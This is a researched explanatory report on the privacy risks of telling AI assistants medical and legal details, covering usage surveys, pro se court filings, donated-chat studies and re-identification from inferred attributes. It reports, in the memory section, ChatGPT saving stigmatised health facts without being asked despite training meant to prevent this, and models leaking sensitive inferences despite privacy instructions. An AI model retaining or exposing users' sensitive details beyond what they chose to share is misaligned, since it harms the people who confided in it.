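# Privacy risks of giving health and legal details to general-purpose AI assistants

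## Why people take medical and legal questions to AI assistants, and what happens to the text

A general-purpose AI assistant is a chatbot that a company offers to the public for any subject. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use these assistants for homework, recipes and computer code, and also for questions they would once have kept for a doctor or lawyer, such as what a biopsy report means, whether to accept a plea offer or how to answer an eviction notice. A patient who asks about a drug interaction names the drugs, and a tenant facing eviction often pastes in the whole notice. These details go to the provider, the company that runs the assistant, which generally doesn't owe the user the duty of confidentiality that a doctor or lawyer would. The privacy risk is that the details reach someone the user would not have told, such as an employer, an insurer, the police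 or the other side in a lawsuit.

### How common the practice is

OpenAI has published the largest count of people who ask an AI assistant about health and wellness. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) reported over 230 million people a week worldwide, and by July its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported more than 300 million. Because the count includes wellness, it covers people planning an exercise routine as well as people who have just received a cancer diagnosis. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) cites company figures showing that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about health care and that users ask 1.6 to 1.9 million questions a week about health insurance.

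Surveys, which do not depend on how a provider sorts messages, suggest that about a third of US adults have used AI for health information or advice. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found in February and March that 32% had done so in the past year. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reported 34% in June, but it asked about eight specific reasons for using a chatbot and set no time limit.

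Fewer people use AI assistants for legal questions than for medical ones, and legal use is harder to count. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users, of whom 47.0% said they discussed health with it and 12.7% said they discussed legal guidance.

Court records give indirect evidence that people take legal questions to AI assistants. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, counted US federal civil cases in which a litigant had no lawyer, known as pro se cases, excluding prisoners' cases and organised mass filings. The pro se share stayed near 11% from fiscal 2005 to 2022, then rose from 11.4% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of pro se cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490 in 2025. The official table, U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Pro Se and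 Non-Pro Se Filings, by District*, gives almost the same total for the year to September 2025, with 41,788 of 249,782 non-prisoner cases. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar rise in the pro se rate among plaintiffs, from 11.33% before generative AI to 16.94% after it.

How much of the rise AI caused is disputed. Shah and Levy call their evidence descriptive, but note that the rise is mostly in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, which depend heavily on a well-organised written account, and hardly at all in patent or securities cases. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations, including growing household debt and federal agencies' retreat from enforcement in 2025. The retreat came too late to explain the jump in fiscal 2024, but debt is harder to rule out.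 Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, compared non-prisoner cases with prisoners' petitions across 89 federal districts and found a relative increase of 6.6 percentage points by fiscal 2025, or 5.7 after adjusting for the earlier trend. But pressure on household budgets would also affect people outside prison more than prisoners, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of AI from that of financial hardship.

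The complaints themselves are more direct evidence that people use AI to write them. Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on a sample of 1,600 federal complaints, and it flagged 1.0% of those from 2023 and 18.0% of those from early 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in more than a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection. Detectors make mistakes, and Georgetown Law objects that the accuracy benchmark Shah and Levy cite did not cover legal text, although their detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints they tested from before the AI period. The exact share matters less for privacy than the fact that an assistant can produce a usable complaint only if someone has given it the facts of the dispute.

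### Why people ask an assistant

The most common reason people take health questions to AI is speed. In KFF's poll, 65% of those who had used AI for health said that wanting quick information or support was a major reason. Seven in ten health care conversations in ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, according to OpenAI figures reported by Axios. Cost and access also matter. In the KFF poll, 19% of users gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, rising to 38% among users under 30. Those who do get an appointment may find it short. OpenAI vice-president Ashley Alexander told reporters that the average American appointment lasts less than 15 minutes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

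Shame is another reason people turn to chatbots. Some 36% of KFF's users said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking up health topics privately, and 18% of all US adults told Pew Research Center that they use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. PBS reported Gallup findings that roughly two in ten users had felt ignored or dismissed by a provider. A chatbot lets these users avoid a human listener, which gives people with the most to hide a particular reason to use one, but it also leaves a written record with a company.

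For legal questions, the usual alternative to an AI assistant is no help at all. Low-income Americans get inadequate or no legal help for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems, and 46% of those who did not seek help cited cost, according to *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America*, a summary of legal aid research by the law firm DK Law. Most of the people affected never go to federal court. Americans file some 20 million civil cases a year, and in 75% of them at least one party has no lawyer, according to Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025). Many of these cases concern evictions, debts or foreclosures.

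Zhang and colleagues model the decision as a choice among hiring a lawyer, going alone and dropping the matter. In an invented example, a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 60% of the time, while a person alone wins 30% of the time and spends effort worth $3,000 on drafting. Going alone makes sense for claims worth between $10,000 and about $23,300. If an assistant cuts the drafting effort to $1,000, the range widens to between about $3,300 and $30,000. The wider range includes small claims that people used to abandon and larger ones that they used to bring to a lawyer. In both cases, the person now tells an assistant about the dispute.

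### The path of a message

Suppose a man tells an AI assistant that he has tested positive for HIV and asks whether he must mention it at his immigration interview next month. HIV is a stigmatised condition, meaning one that can lead to discrimination or shame if others learn of it. The test result and the interview are both disclosures, meaning facts a user states in a message or an uploaded file.

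His app or browser encrypts the message so that someone watching the network cannot read it, then sends it to the provider's servers. Software there decrypts it because the model needs readable text, so encryption in transit does not prevent the provider from reading the message. The servers typically add the earlier messages in the conversation and any attached files, run the model and send back an answer.

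The provider then stores the exchange in a log tied to the man's account, which he sees as his chat history. OpenAI also encrypts stored ChatGPT conversations. This protects against a thief who copies the disks, but the company must still be able to decrypt the text to show it to the man again. Retention is how long a provider keeps a conversation, including any time after the user deletes it, and it varies by provider and account type.

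The assistant may also save some facts about the user to chat memory and use them in later conversations. A diagnosis could then appear months later in an answer about something else, perhaps while another person is looking at the screen. ChatGPT users can turn memory off or open a temporary chat, which creates no memories.

Finally, the provider may use the conversation for training, the process of adjusting a model's internal numbers so that its output better fits a large body of examples. Whether this happens depends on the provider's terms and the user's settings. OpenAI does not train on medical records that a US user connects to ChatGPT, or on any conversation that draws on them, whatever the user's settings. If the man types his diagnosis instead, his ordinary training setting applies. People also tend to type such details. When OpenAI gave early testers a separate area for health,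 more than 70% of their health conversations took place outside it.

### Privacy, confidentiality and privilege

People often use these words as if they were interchangeable, and the differences decide what protection a user has.

Privacy, the broadest of these concepts, concerns who gets to know things about a person, whether or not anyone has promised to keep them secret. A stranger who reads a patient's test result over her shoulder in a waiting room invades her privacy, even though the stranger never made such a promise.

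Confidentiality is a duty not to pass on information one has received. A doctor who tells a patient's employer about the diagnosis breaches it. The duty comes from the doctor's role and from law, so not everyone who later receives the information is bound by it. HIPAA, the US law that requires healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors to protect patient records, does not bind OpenAI or Anthropic when people share health details with their chatbots, as The Washington Times (2026) noted in an AI-assisted summary of an Associated Press story.

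Attorney-client privilege is narrower than confidentiality but much stronger within its limits. It prevents a court from forcing disclosure of confidential communications between client and lawyer made for legal advice. If a man accused of burglary tells his lawyer where he was that night, the prosecutor cannot make the lawyer repeat it. A friend who promised to keep the same secret would usually have to answer if a court ordered it. An AI provider's promise not to share conversations is closer to the friend's promise than to privilege. US courts have begun to rule on whether privilege can ever cover what a person types into an assistant.

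### Contextual integrity

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a man who tells a chatbot about his HIV test has not necessarily given up his privacy. The theory holds that every setting has norms about where information may go, and that a breach of privacy occurs when information flows against the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Tran and colleagues list five features that describe any such flow, and applying them to the man's diagnosis shows what changes when he shares it with a chatbot.

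| Feature of the flow | Telling a doctor | Telling a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Type of information | HIV test result | HIV test result |
| Whom it is about | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | The patient | The patient |
| Recipient | A doctor | The provider |
| Transmission principle (the terms on which it moves) | In confidence, for treatment | Under the provider's terms and the user's settings |

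The norms of medicine allow the doctor to send the result to a specialist, as the patient would expect, but not to an advertiser. The man's own message to the chatbot breaks no norm, since he chose to send it. But he may have typed it expecting the privacy of a doctor's office, while the provider handles it as customer data. The provider can then pass it on in a way that complies with every term he accepted and still breaks the norms he reasonably expected to apply.

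The theory is weak here because it needs settled norms, and chatbots are too new to have many. To find out which norms users hold, Tran and colleagues showed each of their 300 respondents 30 short scenarios in which someone shared the respondent's ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios varied the recipient, purpose, content, location and safeguards. Asking for consent, making the data anonymous and removing personal details changed how appropriate people found the sharing. Whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company had no detectable effect, and neither did the purpose, even between research and advertising.

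That result fits poorly with contextual integrity, which implies that the recipient should matter a great deal. The researchers suggest that respondents may object to the sharing whoever receives the data, or that the scenarios missed the distinctions users care about. Responses from 300 Americans to hypothetical scenarios are not enough to determine which explanation is right. They do suggest that users do not think others may freely take their chats, and 82% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive.

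### What detail adds to an answer

Withholding details also carries risk, because a vague question often gets a worse answer. Someone who asks whether ibuprofen is safe and leaves out that she takes a blood thinner may get reassurance that is wrong for her. Likewise, a deadline for suing can depend on the state and the date of the injury. OpenAI says that added context makes conversations more useful, for example when ChatGPT compares a new lab result with earlier ones. The company has an interest in saying so, but the point is sound. In Pew Research Center's survey, 47% of users called the health information they got extremely or very helpful, and another 48% called it somewhat helpful.

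Satisfaction is weaker evidence than results, and the results are mixed. In an Oxford study of 1,300 people that The Washington Times summarised, chatbots identified the condition in 95% of written medical cases, yet people who used them made no better decisions than people who relied on web searches or their own judgment. Part of the gap could be due to worried people leaving out relevant facts that the written cases include. The benefit in court is even less certain. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes Levy as saying that pro se litigants still very rarely win, while Georgetown Law reads his and Shah's data as showing somewhat fewer losses and more settlements since ChatGPT's release.

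The details that improve an answer don't always identify the person. Advice about ibuprofen depends on whether the patient takes a blood thinner, not on the patient's name. But a date of injury can both determine a legal deadline and help a stranger match the conversation to a public court file.

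## What patients and litigants tell AI assistants

The number of people who ask an assistant about health or law doesn't show how much they reveal. Someone can ask what a normal blood pressure is without disclosing anything about herself, or she can give her own readings, age and medicines. To find out what people type, researchers have to read real conversations, often ones that users have agreed to share. One team has now done this on a large scale for health, but there is much less evidence for law.

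### Health details in donated conversations

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Participants were recruited through the online work platform Clickworker. They exported their full chat histories in February 2026 and gave their age, gender and country. Two-thirds were men, and more than three-quarters were under 35.

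There were too many conversations to read by hand, so Zaman and Hoque used Llama 3.3 70B, a language model they could run offline without sending the donors' text to another company. They gave it only the users' messages, not ChatGPT's replies. The model sorted each conversation with health data into one of seven categories, based on the most serious health detail in it, and scored every conversation's privacy risk from 1 (no personal health data) to 5 (extreme risk).

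By this measure, 21.31% of the conversations contained personal health data, and about 3.6% scored 4 or 5. The table shows what the health data consisted of, and its last column covers facts that ChatGPT saved to memory, which Zaman and Hoque examined separately.

| Most serious health detail | Risk score under the rules | Share of health conversations | Share of health entries in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
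| Age, gender or occupation, given with a health question | 2 | about 40% | 62.26% |
| Diet, exercise, sleep or supplements | 2 | about 25% | 17.11% |
| Symptoms or vital signs | 3 | 16.02% | 4.31% |
| Living conditions that affect health | 3 | 0.6% | 2.86% |
| Hospital, clinic or doctor | 4 | 8.57% | 6.45% |
| Stigmatised condition | 5 | 8.13% | 4.66% |
| Patient number or other direct identifier | 5 | 1.7% | 2.35% |

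Much of this material is mild. About two-thirds of the health conversations fall in the first two rows, which include a 68-year-old retired woman's request for exercises she can do at home. That helps explain why 21.31% is so much higher than OpenAI's figure for health care, which is just over 5%, although OpenAI's figure counts messages rather than conversations.

Stigmatised conditions account for 8.13% of the health conversations, or about 3,100. The category covers mental health, sexual and reproductive health, HIV and other sexually transmitted infections, and substance use. These conversations make up only 1.7% of the whole dataset, but the median donor had 75 conversations, and at that rate a history of that length would include one or two about a stigmatised condition. Some accounts probably hold many and others none, but Zaman and Hoque counted conversations rather than people, so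 their totals do not show how these conversations are distributed.

Health data appeared in 26.9% of women's conversations and 18.2% of men's. The share was 33.1% in Brazil and 18% or 19% in each of the other three countries.

### How far the numbers hold up

Some features of the method lower the count of disclosures. Software replaced names, places and phone numbers with placeholders before the model scored the conversations, so the study can't show how often users typed their own names or addresses. The text OpenAI received therefore identified people more readily than the text the model scored. The model placed 8.57% of health conversations in the hospital and doctor category, presumably because the software missed some names or because the model counted placeholders and general requests for a clinic. The model also could not handle Hausa and other Nigerian languages, so it probably missed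 disclosures in those languages.

Other features raise the count. Zaman and Hoque told the model to treat any symptom, drug or lab result as the user's own unless the user said it was someone else's. In one of their anonymised examples of a stigmatised condition, a user asks how long a flare-up lasts for "someone newly diagnosed with HIV". That user could be a patient, a nursing student or a patient's brother.

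The two authors reviewed 200 of the model's decisions and found 94% of them correct. They judged whether each decision followed the scoring rules, so counting a student's question as a disclosure would be marked correct if the rules treat it as one. They also drew the sample from across the health categories, so it reveals little about disclosures the model missed.

The paper's tables have other problems, some of them trivial. Zaman and Hoque report 141,229 conversations without health data and 38,165 with it, a total of 337 more than the dataset contains. Adding up the counts for each risk score gives 37,828 health conversations, or 21.13%, so the error barely changes the result.

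The paper makes a more important mistake about Pakistan. In the conversations from that country, 81.9% posed no risk and 3.2% scored 4 or 5, the same share as in India, while Brazil stood out. The paper instead uses 86.3%, a figure from its table on memory entries, as the share of chats that posed no risk. It concludes that users in Pakistan almost never shared high-risk data and suggests that people there keep health matters within the family.

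The scores don't always follow the rules either. The rules reserve a 4 for details such as the name of a hospital or doctor, but a message from a 28-year-old woman in Mumbai with dengue fever got a 4 without naming one. The model seems to have considered the combination of age, place and illness. That is reasonable, because such combinations can identify someone, but it means a high score may reflect either how sensitive a fact is or how easily it could be traced to a person.

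The study shows that these users often gave ChatGPT health details and that the most serious details were a small minority. It can't support precise rates, especially for the US or Europe. The donors may also be unusual, since people willing to share their whole chat history may be less guarded than most, or they may have deleted their most sensitive chats first.

### What ChatGPT saved to memory

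The exports from 766 of the donors also contained 7,051 memory entries, about one for every 25 conversations in the dataset. Zaman and Hoque present strong evidence that ChatGPT saves most facts without being asked. They also conclude that it disproportionately keeps the most serious ones, but their tables do not support this.

They found that 95.36% of entries did not follow an explicit request. They counted a request only if the user's message just before the save contained a phrase such as "remember this" or "save to memory", or a close variant, in English, Portuguese, Hindi or Urdu. This test would miss a request in unusual words or one made a few messages earlier. But such misses would have to be extremely common to change the overall finding, and an earlier audit they cite reached a similar result.

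The paper overstates the case in saying that this contradicts OpenAI's help pages, which told users that they controlled what ChatGPT remembered. Its appendix describes a help page warning that ChatGPT might save details without being asked. A stronger criticism, also based on the appendix, is that OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information proactively, yet 135 of the saved entries concerned stigmatised conditions. One, altered in the paper to protect the user, recorded outpatient treatment for opioid addiction. Unless users had asked ChatGPT to save nearly all of these entries, the training did not work reliably.

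High-risk material, scored 4 or 5, makes up about 3.6% of both memory entries and conversations, which suggests that ChatGPT does not favour severe facts when saving. Stigmatised conditions make up a smaller share of health entries in memory (4.66%) than of health conversations (8.13%), but their shares of all memory entries (1.9%) and all conversations (1.7%) are close. Symptoms fall from 16.02% in conversations to 4.31% in memory, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that memory turns passing symptoms into a permanent medical profile, although the paper does give examples of this happening. Direct identifiers, such as patient numbers, are the only severe category clearly more common in memory, at about 1% of entries compared with 0.35% of conversations, but this finding rests on only 68 entries.

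Zaman and Hoque also report that 41.11% of memory entries contain health data, apparently twice the rate in conversations. But only 18.31% of entries scored above 1, and a score of 1 means no personal health data, so at least 1,608 entries must have a health category and a score that contradicts it. Most of these seem to be notes on age, occupation or habits, which may have nothing to do with health once ChatGPT stores them without the question that prompted them. The scoring rules also assign a 5 to every stigmatised condition and direct identifier. There are 203 such entries, but only 96 entries scored 5.

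A better test would follow each conversation and record which of its facts ChatGPT saved. The audit may now be hard to repeat because, by September 2026, OpenAI had replaced the list of separate entries with a memory summary as the default, and exports no longer appear to include the entries.

A saved fact can resurface in front of someone else regardless of how ChatGPT chooses what to save. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed someone who shared an account with a partner and learned about the partner's health from the chatbot. The researchers do not establish whether chat memory was the cause. The person found it funny, but such a disclosure would be more serious if it revealed an HIV diagnosis that the partner had kept private.

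### What people reveal in legal questions

There is no comparable research on legal questions. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (Kuk and Harasta, 2025) has the earliest useful figures, from an experiment by Frank Bold, a Czech group that runs a law firm and a non-profit legal advice service. Between May and July 2023, Frank Bold let the public put legal questions to GPT-4 through its website, and 1,252 people sent 3,847 relevant queries.

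In 29.95% of the queries, users gave facts about their own situation. Kuk and Harasta used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to identify these queries and did not check the results, so the true share could be quite different. The median query was 117 characters long, about one sentence. The longest was 8,499 characters, and the longest queries typically included text from documents or past emails.

Kuk, who removed personal information before sharing the data with Harasta, found the amount of detail "staggering". Kuk and Harasta doubt that a human lawyer would have needed so much. They suggest that users didn't know which facts were legally relevant and were afraid to leave out something essential. The service may have made this worse by taking a single question and allowing no follow-up, which gave users only one chance to include everything. A lawyer, by contrast, can start with a short account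 and ask for what is missing.

This was also not a general-purpose assistant. Users had to register with a full name and email address, which may have deterred some. Others may have trusted the service more than ChatGPT because it carried the name of a legal organisation.

*Legal Guidance in the Wild* (Mohseni and Spanakis, 2026) used WildChat, a collection of about a million logged ChatGPT conversations, and identified 972 in which someone wanted practical legal guidance. Immigration was the most common subject, at 14.1%, followed by criminal law at 11.4%. In both areas, a disclosure to the wrong person could lead to deportation or prison. In 52.1% of all the conversations with legal content, the user mainly asked about their rights and options, for example whether a landlord could evict them. It's difficult to get a useful answer to such a question without describing what happened.

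Mohseni and Spanakis did not count the personal facts in these conversations. They also chose a sample rich in legal material, so their figures don't show how common legal questions are on ChatGPT. The Czech figure of 29.95% is therefore the only rate of legal disclosure in these studies, and it comes from one service in 2023.

*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) looks instead at what chatbots ask users for. The team, based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, took 65 court cases about people who had given legal advice without a licence and rewrote each as a script in which a user describes a legal problem to a chatbot and makes three requests. They ran the scripts on 23 models, and four practising attorneys each reviewed ten of the resulting conversations.

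In one conversation, an OpenAI model offered to fill out an immigration form and asked whether the user had overstayed a visa, violated the terms of a visa, been arrested or been removed from the country. The immigration attorney objected that a chatbot should not offer this without clear protections for such sensitive information. Escher and colleagues searched the other conversations and found that six more models, including ones from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, had asked whether the user or a relative had ever been deported.

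In their introduction, Escher and colleagues say chatbots ask for sensitive information that legal advice does not require. The attorney's objection was narrower: a client who answers a lawyer's questions has protections that a chatbot user may lack. An immigration lawyer would normally want to know about a past deportation or arrest, and the attorneys in the study more often complained that chatbots asked too few questions. The finding is also limited because it started with a single conversation, the researchers do not report how often each model asked, and no real user answered.

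### Why people disclose

The large surveys show that speed, cost and shame lead people to use AI assistants. Interviews help explain why people then reveal so much, but they involve small groups who already use chatbots, so they cannot show how common a behaviour is. Most of these interviews concern mental health. Tran and colleagues found that 26.7% of the ChatGPT users they surveyed had sought mental health support from it, about twice the share who had discussed legal guidance.

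People find it easier to disclose things when no human is listening. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. One woman felt safer describing trauma to ChatGPT because it was not a person and would not judge her. Purohit and Heuer (2026), in *A Conditional Companion*, heard similar reasons from 20 people in the UK with mental health conditions, who also liked disclosing things at their own pace.

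Chatbots also elicit personal details by asking follow-up questions, which search engines don't usually do. Of the 18 people whom Kaleva and colleagues interviewed about sexual and reproductive health, seven had asked only general questions and 11 had given personal information. Some listed the dates of their periods to work out when they were fertile. One described her symptoms during an abortion at home, and another shared the results of a hormone test. Participants reported that the chatbot's follow-up questions encouraged them to reveal more, and one had not experienced this anywhere else online.

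Some of the participants knowingly gave more details to get a more personal answer. In the Berkeley audit, 21 of the 23 models became more likely to give legal advice when the script included the user's location, with a median increase of 4.4 percentage points. The advice was not necessarily better, but it may feel more useful to someone who wants a direct answer.

Many people confide in chatbots without deciding to. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed US users for six months, starting with 18 and asking eight of them to keep a diary for four weeks. Most had begun with work, school or planning tasks and drifted into personal matters, often without noticing. They mentioned diagnoses, trauma and money problems even while using the chatbot for something else. Legal questions can also come up partway through a conversation. In the WildChat sample, 31.4%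 of people who wanted legal guidance first asked for it after their opening message, although Mohseni and Spanakis used a model for that count and did not have people check it.

Some users also think they have disclosed little worth stealing. Kwesi and colleagues found that several participants worried more about credit card numbers than about what they had revealed about their mental health. One man had told the chatbot about his weight and self-image, which he didn't want to burden his wife with, and assumed that nobody would care because his life was nothing special. He was thinking of a hacker looking for money, but an employer or an opponent in a custody case might have a strong interest in the same conversation.

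### What protection users think they have

Seven of the 21 people in the mental health interviews wrongly assumed that HIPAA or similar medical privacy rules applied to their chats. One remembered signing confidentiality papers with her therapists and supposed that ChatGPT's terms of service contained the same promise. Thirteen of the 21 had never read a privacy policy.

Most of the others were vague or doubtful. Seventeen had a loose idea of how a company might store or use what they wrote. In the reproductive health study, 13 of 18 either did not know which privacy rules applied or had little confidence in them. Fifteen thought the company would keep copies of anything they deleted. Some thought closing the browser or telling the chatbot to forget the conversation might be enough to delete it.

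The survey by Tran and colleagues suggests that such doubts are common. Respondents rated their agreement that their chats would stay private from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement), and the average was 40. Many people confide in a chatbot while suspecting that someone else may read what they write, so misplaced faith in the law explains only some of the disclosure.

Eleven of Kwesi's participants took no precautions to protect their privacy. Seven of them saw possible harm but cared more about feeling better now, and five thought that protecting themselves was pointless. Vecchione and colleagues found that people who understood how companies handle chat data were not reliably more worried or more careful. Several had no affordable therapist to turn to instead, so being careful would have meant giving up the only support they had.

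The other ten participants in Kwesi's study tried to protect themselves, usually by leaving out names and dates. One woman asked the chatbot to treat her problems as those of a 65-year-old character in a book. She was between 65 and 74 herself, so the character's age revealed her approximate age. Another muted her camera and microphone, which did not protect the text she typed.

A specific threat that people can picture, such as a prosecutor reading their chats, seems to change behaviour more than a general concern about privacy. Fifteen of the 18 people interviewed by Kaleva and colleagues were comfortable or neutral about using chatbots for reproductive health, but 12 had legal worries about abortion. In states that ban abortion, two had asked or would ask a chatbot about it, while six avoided asking mainly because of the legal risk. In states where it is legal, five would ask and four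 would not. With so few people, the comparison is only suggestive.

People involved in other legal disputes, such as a tenant who admits to missing rent payments or a man who describes the night of his arrest, may not expect the other side to be able to obtain the conversation. These interviews do not show whether they do, because none of the interviewers set out to study litigants.

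## What can be inferred from a conversation, and when it identifies someone

Users who try to protect their privacy usually leave out their names, but a reader can still infer facts they did not state. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to write to a conference hotel and request a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. A reader could guess that she has diabetes, but would need more than this request to work out who she is. Anyone judging a message before sending it therefore needs to consider what they have stated, what a reader could infer, and whether the details point to one person.

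*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models that write messages for a user and remember facts about them. The researchers told the models to protect the user's privacy, then had a second model read each reply and guess the user's health condition, religion or financial situation. Three of the five models named the sensitive fact in fewer than 1% of cases, but the second model guessed it in 16% to 25%. It was allowed three guesses, and a case counted if any of five replies gave the fact away. To exclude lucky guesses, the researchers subtracted how often the second model named the same fact when the model writing the reply had no record of it.

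### Recovering a profile from one conversation

*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model could learn about someone from a single conversation. The study used 240 profiles from a US government health survey, 80 each from people with low, moderate and serious psychological distress, and looked at 21 attributes, including age, sex, occupation, mental health conditions and counselling.

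Claude played the person in each profile, with instructions to treat personal information as private and not to volunteer it. GPT-5.4 played the chatbot without seeing the profile. The simulated user sent about 12 messages on average. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 only the transcript and asked for up to three ranked guesses about each attribute.

On average, the model found enough evidence to guess nine of the 21 attributes, or 43%. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. Multiplying each accuracy figure by 43% gives the paper's main result, that a conversation exposes 33% to 41% of a profile. The accuracy figures sound more alarming because they exclude the attributes the model did not try to guess.

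Wang and colleagues also looked at the six attributes they considered most sensitive: mental health conditions, distress level, current counselling, counselling in the past year, and the severity and frequency of depression. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one of these, and 45.0% exposed all six. Both figures are generous because they count an attribute as exposed if any of the model's three guesses was right. The distress scale has only three levels, so three different guesses always include the right one. The model's first guess about the frequency of depression was right in 32.1% of conversations, so first guesses alone could have exposed all six attributes in no more than 32.1%.

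Longer conversations exposed only slightly more than short ones, and the user's level of distress made no detectable difference.

Wang and colleagues count an attribute as disclosed whenever the model found evidence for it, whether the user stated it or the model inferred it. A user who writes that she sees a therapist could therefore count the same as one who only mentions a Thursday appointment. The 33% to 41% range includes both, so it does not show how much users would still reveal if they deleted every direct statement.

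### What synthetic users can and cannot show

Synthetic users let researchers check every guess against a known answer without exposing a real patient. But their conversations are a language model's imitation of how a distressed person would write. To check their realism, Wang and colleagues ran the same analysis on HOPE, a collection of real counselling transcripts. The model found evidence for almost the same number of attributes in each, 9.03 in the synthetic conversations and 9.11 in the real ones, but the attributes differed.

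| Attribute | Share of synthetic conversations revealing it | Share of real counselling transcripts revealing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health conditions | 97.5% | 57.5% |
| Severity of depression | 85.8% | 27.4% |
| Age | 47.1% | 87.7% |
| Sex | 25.4% | 85.8% |
| Education | 27.9% | 59.9% |
| Region of the country | 0.4% | 12.3% |

The synthetic users talked about their symptoms and said little about the rest of their lives. The study therefore probably overstates how often a conversation exposes a mental health condition and understates how often it exposes the ordinary facts that help identify someone. The real transcripts are also an imperfect guide to conversations with AI assistants, because the clients were talking to human counsellors.

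### Comparing the guesses with base rates

A model can also score high by ignoring the conversation and always guessing the most common answer. Its accuracy would then equal the base rate, which is how common that answer is in the group. Wang and colleagues do not compare their results with base rates, but their design allows the comparison for distress. The profiles were split evenly among three distress levels, so always choosing the same level would be right 33.3% of the time. The model's first guess was right 64.8% of the time, so it did use information in the text. Its 93.0% accuracy on sexual orientation is much weaker evidence of inference, because most US adults are straight and always answering "straight" would probably score about as well.

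Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used real conversations and compared their results with base rates. The conversations were apparently the same donated ChatGPT histories, from four countries, that Zaman and Hoque searched for health details. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked Llama 3.3 70B to guess each person's age group, gender and country from the remaining messages.

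The model's guesses were scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model is usually right when it names a group and also finds most of that group's members. The model scored 0.86 for country, compared with 0.26 for always choosing the most common answer. It scored 0.76 for gender, compared with 0.52, and 0.51 for age group, compared with 0.23. For gender, these figures imply that the model guessed correctly for about 76% of users, while guessing that everyone was a man would have been correct for 66%.

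The country result may partly reflect what users stated. The paper is inconsistent about whether place names stayed in the text, and a message that mentions Lagos makes the user's country easy to guess. Many Brazilians also wrote in Portuguese, and redacting personal details would not hide the language.

The errors followed stereotypes. The model tended to label users who asked technical questions as men, those who wrote fluent English as American, and those interested in recent technology as young. It labelled nearly half the women as men and placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group. A wrong inference can also hurt someone, for example if an insurer or employer acts on a condition the person does not have.

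### What accumulates over time

Chat memory can increase what a user's record reveals. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated 300 users with profiles from US census data. Each user talked to an assistant 80 times, and only one version of the assistant could consult summaries of earlier conversations. By the later sessions, a model could correctly infer more of the users' 24 attributes from that version's records than from the other's, and the gap generally grew.

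The assistants brought up facts from earlier, and users confirmed them or added detail. For example, someone who had once mentioned changing shifts might get advice that assumed shift work, then reply by naming their job. In a pilot with eight real people, every participant also revealed more when memory was on.

Refusing to answer could still reveal an attribute. When simulated users were instructed not to state their attributes, non-citizens declined to discuss citizenship more often than citizens did, and after a refusal the model's next guess moved towards "not a citizen". The same happened with disability and lack of health insurance.

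### How ordinary details single someone out

Even a detailed profile may not identify anyone. The most detailed one in the study by Wang and colleagues described a married 43-year-old woman with a child and a master's degree, who treated patients in a hospital and had anxiety and depression. It did not include a location, and many Americans could fit the description.

Knowing where someone lives narrows the set of people who could have written a message. Suppose a message to an assistant reveals that its writer is a 34-year-old woman who works as a nurse, lives in a city of 500,000 and is in treatment for opioid addiction. The city limits the possible writers to its residents, and each of the other details reduces the number further.

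| Detail | Share who match | Expected number of people left |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the city | | 500,000 |
| Woman | 50% | 250,000 |
| Aged 34 | 1.5% | 3,750 |
| Nurse | 2% | 75 |
| In opioid treatment | 0.5% | 0.375, or about 0.4 |

An expected 0.4 people means that a city of this size would have, on average, 0.4 people with this combination of details. In this case at least one person fits, because the woman who wrote the message does. If every other resident has the same small chance of matching, the probability that none of them does is about 69%, so the details probably single her out.

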